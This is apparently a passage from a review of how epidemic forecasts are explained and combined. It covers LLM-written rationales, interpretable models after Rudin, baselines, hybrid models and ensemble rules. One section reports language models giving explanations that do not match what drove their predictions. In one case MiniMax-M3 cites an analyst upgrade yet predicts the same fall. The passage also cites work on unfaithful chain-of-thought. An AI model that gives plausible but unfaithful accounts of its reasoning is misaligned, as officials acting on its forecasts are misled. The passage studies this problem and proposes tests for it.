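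Only EpiMap-LLM's forecasts came with a two-sentence rationale. The published example attributes a recent fall to disrupted reporting and suggests that the underlying trend is still upward. The practitioners rated each system from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them interpret anomalies, how confident they would be in acting on it, and how far they trusted it overall:

| System | Interpreting anomalies | Confidence to act | Overall trust |
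|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.15 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| ContiFormer | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| EpiMap-LLM, with rationale | 4.35 | 4.10 | 4.25 |

These are large differences, but the rationales may not account for all of them, because EpiMap-LLM also made better forecasts. In a separate test on provisional data, it detected 72% of surges (defined as a rise of at least 20% in two weeks), while ContiFormer detected 48%. The practitioners did not know which system was which but could see that only one gave reasons. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to show practitioners EpiMap-LLM's forecasts without rationales and ContiFormer's forecasts with equally fluent rationales. The question about anomalies also favoured EpiMap-LLM, because a forecast without a rationale can hardly explain why last week's count looks odd.

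The study measured opinions rather than decisions. Almost a third of EpiMap-LLM's surge warnings in the separate test were false alarms, and a stock sentence about late reports could make these as convincing as the correct warnings. Hu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want larger studies in real surveillance work.

There is better evidence that the rationales at least concern something the model uses. When the researchers removed the component that represents reporting practices, the average error rose by 38% on the weekly influenza data, which agencies revise heavily, and by 9% on daily COVID-19 data. But this average effect can't show that late reports explain a particular week's forecast. A developer could test that by replacing the embeddings for provisional data with those for final data. If the forecast barely changed, late reports would not be the reason for it, even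 if the rationale sounded sensible. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Changing the event and asking again

*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in roughly this way, using questions about share prices and road traffic. The model receives a series of past values and a description of an event, chooses a category for what will happen next, and explains its choice. The researchers then change either the event or the past values so that the correct answer changes too, and ask the model the new question separately.

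MiniMax-M3 answered a pair of questions about a share whose price had fallen from 100 to 89.8 over 30 days. In the first, an analyst had downgraded the share, and the model predicted a strong fall, citing the downgrade. The second question replaced the downgrade with an upgrade, which the model correctly described as positive, but it still predicted a strong fall. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

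Gong and colleagues changed one factor between paired questions and measured how often a model's explanations cited that factor. Among the pairs where the explanations cited it, they counted how often the model answered both questions correctly, which they treat as support for the explanation. DeepSeek v4 Flash cited the event in 100% of the pairs where the event changed, but it answered both questions correctly in only 17.5% of these pairs in finance and 33.3% in traffic.

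The 17.5% is roughly a minimum for how often the event affected the prediction in the finance questions, so the other 82.5% of explanations were not necessarily unfaithful. A model that ignored the event could get both answers in a pair right only through random variation, because the correct answers always differ. But a model can respond to the event and still get an answer wrong, since the possible answers are a strong or weak rise and a strong or weak fall. If it switches from a strong fall to a weak rise when the correct answer is a strong rise, it has responded to the event, but the pair counts as unsupported.

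The correct answers for these pairs also come from rules that the researchers derived from earlier work on markets and traffic, and a model might have good reasons to disagree with a rule. People found the questions difficult too. On finance questions where the past values changed, three human annotators got both answers right in 53% of pairs on average, compared with 20% for the best model.

The results varied greatly between subject areas. When the event changed, GPT-5.4's explanations had support in 5% of finance pairs and 63% of traffic pairs, while Qwen-Plus's had support in 61% and 13%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 110 such pairs in total, but a developer can't assume that a model whose explanations are supported for traffic will do as well for influenza.

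A health agency could test a rationale itself by keeping the admissions history fixed and changing "schools reopen on Monday" to "schools stay closed on Monday". If the median is 1,000 both times and both rationales cite the schools, the schools do not explain the median. The agency should measure how far each quantile moves and in which direction. Checking whether the forecasts are correct would test their accuracy, not the explanation.

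The problem also occurs outside forecasting. Gong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Having a forecasting model write its reasons first would therefore not be enough to make them faithful.

### Can a reader predict the forecast?

In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict a model's forecast. They give a language model the past data, the finished forecast and an analysis of which time points mattered most. The language model then explains the forecast in two or three sentences, without specific figures. GPT-4, standing in for a human reader, tries to reproduce the forecast from the past data, with and without the explanation.

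For the forecasting network DeepAR on tourism data, the explanations reduced the average distance between GPT-4's guesses and the network's forecasts from 0.455 to 0.291, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (the worst score). But explanations that the researchers generated for a random forecast reduced the distance to 0.341, about 70% of that improvement. Much of the benefit evidently came from a summary of the past data, which gives little information about how DeepAR used those data.

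An explanation can also score well on this test by describing the forecast instead of giving a reason for it. "Admissions will keep rising, but more slowly" would help a reader sketch the curve without explaining why the model predicts it. Aksu and colleagues partly address this with a second test, in which GPT-4 creates a new series that fits the explanation and then predicts the model's forecast for that series. An explanation that suits only the original numbers should fail. But because the new series is made to fit the explanation, the test is unlikely to reveal the conditions under which the explanation stops working.

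The score also depends on the reader. Aksu and colleagues tried Llama-3 in place of GPT-4 and found that, without explanations, it predicted the forecasts better than GPT-4 did, but that explanations helped it little or not at all. They chose GPT-4 because their test needs a reader that benefits from explanations. An experienced epidemiologist, who can already guess roughly where a flu curve is heading, might also gain little from them.

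In a smaller study with 20 series, people drew the forecast they expected before and after reading an explanation. Explanations that had passed both automated tests brought their drawings 5% closer to the model's forecast, while explanations that had failed both moved them 11% further away. The series were short and yearly, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with weekly admissions around a peak.

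### Words and the width of the range

A rationale could convey uncertainty by stating a probability, but that probability would need checking like any other. Du and colleagues describe PandemicLLM's confidence as a robust indicator of reliability because its accuracy rises with its confidence. When they kept only forecasts with confidence above 85%, one version was right 73% of the time one week ahead and 64% three weeks ahead. Its confidence is useful for sorting forecasts, but an official who took 85% literally would be too sure of them. Replacing the figure with words such as "very likely" would make the error harder to notice.

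Fluent rationales might also make readers think a forecast's interval is narrower than it is. The closest evidence is that practitioners who rated EpiMap-LLM said its rationales made them more confident when making operational judgements under uncertainty. Their confidence may have been justified, but Hu and colleagues did not fully evaluate the calibration of the model's forecasts. They also did not ask the practitioners how wide a range of outcomes they expected. The study by Aksu and colleagues can't settle the question either, because its participants drew a single forecast.

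An experiment could test whether a written rationale makes readers overconfident in a forecast. Suppose two groups see the same 80% interval, from 800 to 1,200 admissions, and only one group reads a rationale. Both groups then estimate the probability of an outcome outside the interval, which should be 20%. If the average answer is 20% without the rationale and 10% with it, the rationale has made readers underestimate the uncertainty.

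A better rationale might describe more than one possibility. Suppose a fall in admissions has a 70% chance of being a holiday reporting gap and a 30% chance of being real. The model forecasts about 1,080 admissions for the coming week in the first case and about 650 in the second. If the rationale mentions only the reporting gap, a manager has no reason to expect 650. Including both forecasts and their probabilities explains most of the range's width and shows her what information would narrow it. The language model should not invent the 70%, but an analyst could estimate it from how often similar falls in past holiday weeks disappeared after corrections.

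### Checking a holiday reporting gap

The best argument for written rationales is that they can describe possible causes, which attention weights cannot. An attention weight of 0.6 on last week's count doesn't show whether the count was low because fewer people fell ill or because offices were closed. A rationale can attribute the low count to hospitals reporting late over Christmas, and an official can phone the hospitals to check. Even if that explanation had no influence on the forecast, it might alert her to a problem with the data that she had missed.

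But the official also needs to know whether the forecast already corrects for the missing reports. In the earlier series, hospitals had reported only 750 of a week's 1,000 admissions. Suppose the model forecasts 1,080 admissions for the coming week, the rationale mentions late reports, and the hospitals confirm the delay. If the model has already corrected for the missing quarter and the official raises the forecast by a third to correct for it again, she will plan for 1,440. If the model forecasts 650 without making the correction, but she believes it has made it, she will plan for far too few patients.

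She can tell which of these situations she is in by rerunning the model with the complete count, but not by phoning the hospitals. If the model had already allowed for the gap, the forecast will hardly change.

The agency could run this test before anyone writes the rationale, and use the language model only to put the result into words: "Last week's count is incomplete. With the full count, the forecast rises from 650 to 1,080." The official can check the first sentence with the hospitals, and an analyst can check the second by repeating the test.

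## Would a simpler model or an ensemble be easier to explain?

Attention maps, learned graphs and written rationales are ways of explaining a network that people can't understand directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for important decisions, developers should instead build models that people can understand, such as short lists of rules, formulas with few terms, or models constrained to be consistent with expert knowledge of the subject.

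### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first reason is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. When an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

Her second reason is that complex models are often only slightly more accurate than simple ones. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors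 in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

She also points out that people often have to combine a prediction with other things they know. A judge who can't see that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime doesn't know how much to adjust the score. Similarly, a hospital manager who learns of late reports doesn't know how much to adjust a forecast without seeing how the model handles them.

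Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Forecast hubs already come close to meeting the weaker rule, because they score every team against the same simple baseline.

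Defenders of black boxes argue that complex models find patterns that simple ones miss. Rudin responds that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if they matter, but she concedes that building one can take computation and expertise that many organizations lack. She also limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data with naturally meaningful features, and accepts that some fields may need a black box, although she hasn't yet found such a field. Claims that a model is interpretable also need checking, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn.

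### How simple models score

The simplest forecast in the American influenza hub, FluSight, repeats last week's count and bases its range on past weekly changes. That sentence explains it almost completely. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared this baseline with the hub's official ensemble. These are the national results for the current week and the next three, using the weighted interval score, where lower is better:

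| Season | Ensemble score | Baseline score | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 80.8% | 63.5% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 91.7% | 71.4% |

An agency that published only the baseline in 2024–25 would have scored 78% worse. That winter was hard to forecast, with two peaks and more than 50,000 admissions in the worst week, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*.

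Other simple models have done better. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) tested ten individual models and nine ensembles or comparison methods on American COVID-19 data. The best individual model was simple exponential smoothing, which averages past counts and gives recent ones more weight. If the latest count has a weight of 0.8, the one before has 0.16 and the one before that 0.032. These weights fully describe how the model calculates its central forecast, unlike most attention weights. The 95% intervals of all 19 methods covered fewer than 95% of outcomes on average.

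Neural networks have had mixed results. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, which treats a flu season as a picture with weeks along one side and states along the other. The network learns to turn random noise into realistic seasons, and it forecasts by filling in the missing part of the current season. In the live FluSight challenge, it came 24th of 27 models in 2023–24 and, after improvements, first of 36 in 2024–25.

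Influpaint's first place was for the average weighted interval score. It came 11th on the relative score, which compares models with the baseline, and its 90% intervals contained only 52.6% of outcomes. It might have suited a manager who needed the median, but it would have been a poor choice for one who opens a ward when the upper end of the interval passes a limit. Lemaitre and Lessler acknowledge that it offers no mechanistic explanation of its forecasts.

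In Europe, Chronos-2 did better than the RespiCast ensemble for forecasts more than one week ahead, and forecasting the countries jointly improved its results further. Ansari and colleagues suggest adding such networks to existing ensembles rather than replacing mechanistic models with them.

The ranking of model types also depends on the conditions. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) tested 14 models on 324 artificial outbreaks in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. Accuracy varied with how fast the disease was spreading, and mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones when forecasting 14 days ahead than when forecasting 7.

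Rudin's stronger rule would therefore be hard to apply to epidemic forecasts. An agency has to choose a model before the season starts, when it doesn't know which models will perform equally well. It also has to decide whether "equally well" refers to the median, the coverage or the score. The weaker rule is more practical if the comparison includes good statistical models as well as the baseline.

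### Parameters with names

The parameters of compartmental models have epidemiological meanings, so these models seem to offer the interpretability Rudin wants, although a parameter can be easy to interpret and still be wrong.

In the simplest such model, each infectious person infects β others a day at the start of an epidemic, and a share γ of infectious people recover each day. Infections then grow at a rate of β − γ, while the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible, is β/γ. Three different sets of parameters can produce the same early growth:

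| β | γ | Average infectious period | Growth rate per day | R₀ | Transmission to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 days | 0.1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 days | 0.1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 days | 0.1 | 2 | 50% |

Infections double in about a week in all three cases. Early counts aren't enough to distinguish between them, and their forecasts for the coming week would be almost the same, so a hospital could use any of them. But an official who asks how much transmission has to fall to stop the growth would get answers ranging from 20% to 50%.

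Modellers usually deal with this by taking some parameters from other studies. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the average infectious period for COVID-19 at 2.5 days and estimates R₀ from the data. The accuracy of the R₀ estimate therefore depends on the assumed infectious period.

### Hybrids

Rama and colleagues also studied a hybrid of a compartmental model and a neural network. Training penalizes the network when its curves violate the compartmental model's equations. The network learns to produce the right curve for any R₀ within a chosen range, and a statistical search then finds the values of R₀ that best fit the observed counts. The hybrid keeps the compartmental model's named parameters and uses the network as a fast substitute for solving the equations.

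The researchers compared this hybrid with conventional random simulations of the same compartmental model. They first tested both methods on two artificial epidemics generated from the same equations. Both recovered the true R₀ to within about 2% and forecast far better than a baseline that repeated the last count. However, the hybrid's 90% intervals contained only 55% of outcomes in one epidemic and 32% in the other. Its intervals reflect uncertainty about the parameters but not the randomness in who infects whom.

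The results were much worse for weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The weighted interval score was 2.6 times the baseline's for the hybrid and 3.9 times the baseline's for the conventional method. Their 90% intervals contained 39% and 44% of outcomes, respectively, compared with 79% for the baseline. Around the peak, both methods' forecasts of deaths three and four weeks ahead were several times too high.

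They also gave markedly different early estimates of the effective reproduction number, which is above 1 while an epidemic grows and below 1 while it shrinks. The two estimates fell below 1 at different times, so for a while an official would have got opposite answers about whether the epidemic was shrinking, even though both fits used the same equations and the same data on deaths.

Rama and colleagues left out lockdowns and changes in movement to keep the comparison simple, so a fuller compartmental model might have done better. But every model leaves something out, and the effect of what is missing may show up in the estimated parameters. If people cut their contacts and the model has no term for this, its estimate of R₀ may fall even though the virus is as infectious as before.

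A mechanistic model also forecast poorly in a live hub. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) compared a hybrid influenza model with the models in Italy's Influcast hub for 2023–24. The hybrid scored better than one of the hub's mechanistic models. That mechanistic model's weighted interval score was 64% worse than the baseline's, and its 50% intervals contained only 4% of outcomes.

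Influpaint combines the two approaches in its training data. Lemaitre and Lessler trained it on 1,240 simulated seasons and only 20 real ones, repeating the real seasons until they made up 30% of the total. Training on real seasons alone made the score 9% worse, and training on simulations alone 12% worse. Although the simulations evidently help, the finished network has no transmission rate or infectious period to inspect.

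### When the official forecast combines many models

The choice between simple and complex models matters less when an agency publishes a combination of both. ECDC combines forecasts because epidemics can be modelled in different ways, and an ensemble doesn't depend on the assumptions of a single model. The European COVID-19 hub first took the mean of its members' forecasts and later the median, according to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*. FluSight also uses the median.

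When an ensemble uses the median of its members' forecasts, one member's forecast can change a lot without affecting the official one. If five models predict 900, 950, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,300 admissions, the ensemble predicts 1,000. If new data then push the highest forecast from 1,300 to 2,000, the ensemble still predicts 1,000, whereas the mean would have risen from 1,050 to 1,190. Attention weights might correctly explain why the fifth model's forecast jumped, but they would not explain the official forecast. The ensemble also takes the median separately for each quantile, so the upper end of the published interval may come from a different model than the median forecast does.

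Hubs can also give more weight to models with good recent scores. Frutos and colleagues tested this using the formula that turns attention scores into attention weights, and capped each model's weight at 30%. These weights are easier to interpret than attention weights because they depend only on each model's recent accuracy. But they varied considerably during each season, and no version was consistently best. A weighted mean based on the previous two weeks scored 20% better nationally than the official ensemble in 2024–25, but its score was 2.3 times as high (worse) in 2022–23. Frutos and colleagues think the unweighted median may be the better choice for now.

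### Averaging quantiles or pooling distributions

The rule for combining forecasts also determines whether readers can see that the models disagree. Suppose one model gives an 80% interval of 800 to 1,000 admissions and another gives 1,200 to 1,400. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 1,000 to 1,200, and with only two models, taking the median gives the same result.

Each model gives the range from 1,000 to 1,200 a probability of only about 10%, but the combined forecast gives it 80%. The combined forecast's interval is also no wider than either model's own, so its width doesn't show that the two forecasts differ.

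The alternative is to pool the distributions, which is equivalent to picking one of the two models at random and drawing an outcome from it. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the pooled 80% interval runs from about 834 to 1,366, and the probability of 1,000 to 1,200 admissions stays at about 10%. The pooled distribution would have two humps, which a chart of only the interval would hide, as in the earlier example of models that disagreed about the peak.

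The rule for combining forecasts can change a decision. If a hospital is overloaded above 1,250 admissions, averaging the quantiles gives a probability of overload of about 3%, while pooling the distributions gives 37%. A manager who opens a ward when that probability reaches 20% would open it only if the distributions were pooled.

The better rule depends on why the models disagree. If each makes its own random errors around the same true value, the outcome is likely to fall between their forecasts, so averaging makes sense. If one model assumes that the peak has passed and the other doesn't, the outcome will probably be near one of the two forecasts, and the average will be a value that is unlikely under both models.

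Pooling can also make intervals too wide. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) pools random samples from its models, as Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. About 90% of outcomes fell within its 90% intervals, but often more than half fell within its 50% intervals. Hubs that collect only quantiles can still pool forecasts if they assume a shape for the tails, as *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* does for FluSight forecasts, using two different shapes.

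The median rule can produce sudden jumps when the forecasts fall into two groups. If six of 11 models forecast 800 to 1,000 admissions and five forecast 1,200 to 1,400, the ensemble forecast is 800 to 1,000. If one model switches from the lower range to the higher one the following week, the ensemble forecast becomes 1,200 to 1,400. An official would see a rise of 400 admissions and might assume that the epidemic had changed, even though ten of the 11 forecasts had stayed the same.

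### Sensible inputs in Anhui

*A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an ensemble for Anhui Province in eastern China as accurate and interpretable. The ensemble combines ARIMA, Prophet (which models trend, season and holidays) and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees). On test data from September 2024 to May 2025, its root mean squared error was 2,042 cases, compared with 2,984 for Prophet and 4,285 for XGBoost.

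Zhu and colleagues used Shapley values to rank the inputs. The previous week's case count came first with an average score of 263, followed by the share of tests positive for influenza A with 141. Temperature and wind speed scored below 30. The researchers call these results "epidemiologically plausible" and write that the results increase confidence in the model's internal logic.

The ranking is weak evidence for this, because a poor model could easily have a similar one. Flu counts usually resemble the previous week's, so almost any model that fits past data will rely on recent counts. XGBoost fitted the training data almost perfectly but did much worse on the test data, and its top inputs might look just as sensible. Zhu and colleagues could check this by publishing the rankings for XGBoost alone and for a deliberately bad model. If an epidemiologist couldn't tell those rankings from the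 ensemble's, the ranking would be no reason to trust the ensemble.

The coefficients that combine the three models can also be misread, because they are not shares of the forecast. They are 0 for ARIMA, 0.405 for Prophet and 0.952 for XGBoost, which add up to 1.357. If Prophet and XGBoost both predicted 1,000 cases, the ensemble would predict 1,357.

The coefficients also don't show which model forecasts best. Zhu and colleagues chose them by fitting the models' predictions to the training data, which XGBoost had already matched almost exactly. XGBoost's high coefficient probably reflects that close match, since Prophet was more accurate on the test data. ARIMA had a coefficient of zero, so it can't have changed the ensemble's forecast, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that its linear extrapolation may have helped to moderate XGBoost's extreme predictions.

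The ensemble's published forecast was 1,162 cases for each of the six weeks from 26 May 2025. Actual cases fell from 1,247 to 908, and all six counts were inside the forecast intervals. An official might ask why the forecast showed no decline as summer began, and a list of the inputs that matter on average over many years doesn't explain that.

### What an agency can explain about an ensemble

An agency can explain which members changed the official forecast without opening any of the models. The analyst compares two successive forecasts for the same calendar week, then puts back each model's old forecast in turn:

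| Model | Last week's median | This week's median | Ensemble median with the old forecast put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 900 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,100 | 950 | 1,100 |
| C | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| D | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| E | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,000 |

The ensemble median has fallen from 1,150 to 1,000. Four models lowered their forecasts, but restoring just one model's earlier forecast changes the median only if that model is B or C. D matters in combination with them, since restoring all three earlier forecasts brings the median back to 1,150. The agency can then ask those teams what changed, which is when a faithful explanation of a single model becomes useful.

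Sometimes the ensemble's membership changes instead. In the retrospective FluSight study, the number of models in the national ensemble ranged from 16 to 31 a week in 2024–25. UKHSA staff leave out a model if its predictions look epidemiologically implausible. An agency that does this should report it, because no analysis of the remaining models would show that one had been left out.

Disagreement is easy to report as a count, such as "six of 11 models forecast fewer than 1,000 admissions". UKHSA also gives the probability that admissions will rise by at least 20% in two weeks, fall by at least 20%, or change by less than that. If 350 of 500 pooled samples show a rise of at least 20%, the probability of that rise is 70%. The agency can publish its past accuracy alongside this figure. In 2024–25, the most likely direction for influenza was correct 63% of the time nationally in England and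 51% of the time for local areas.

Kennedy and colleagues also worked out when each model helps. They reran UKHSA's models for the whole winter, formed every possible ensemble of three, and compared the average score of the ensembles containing a given model with the average for all the ensembles. For influenza, a model that tends to continue exponential growth did the most harm around the peak, while models that predict a flat line or a return to the average did well. Because these models are simple, an analyst can explain why each one helped or hurt, whereas for a neural network the same calculation would show when it failed but not why. This supports Rudin's case for using readable models even in an ensemble.

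Combining models did not help with every disease. UKHSA's influenza ensemble had an average score 58% better than that of its individual models, but its COVID-19 ensemble was about 2% worse than the individual models' average. (The abstract reports a 2% improvement, which contradicts the scores in the text.)

The record for similar weeks may also have gaps where officials most need it. UKHSA paused its forecasts over Christmas 2024, just as influenza admissions peaked. The reruns fill this gap, but they use revised data and end-of-season versions of the models, so they probably make the forecasts look better than they would have been at the time.
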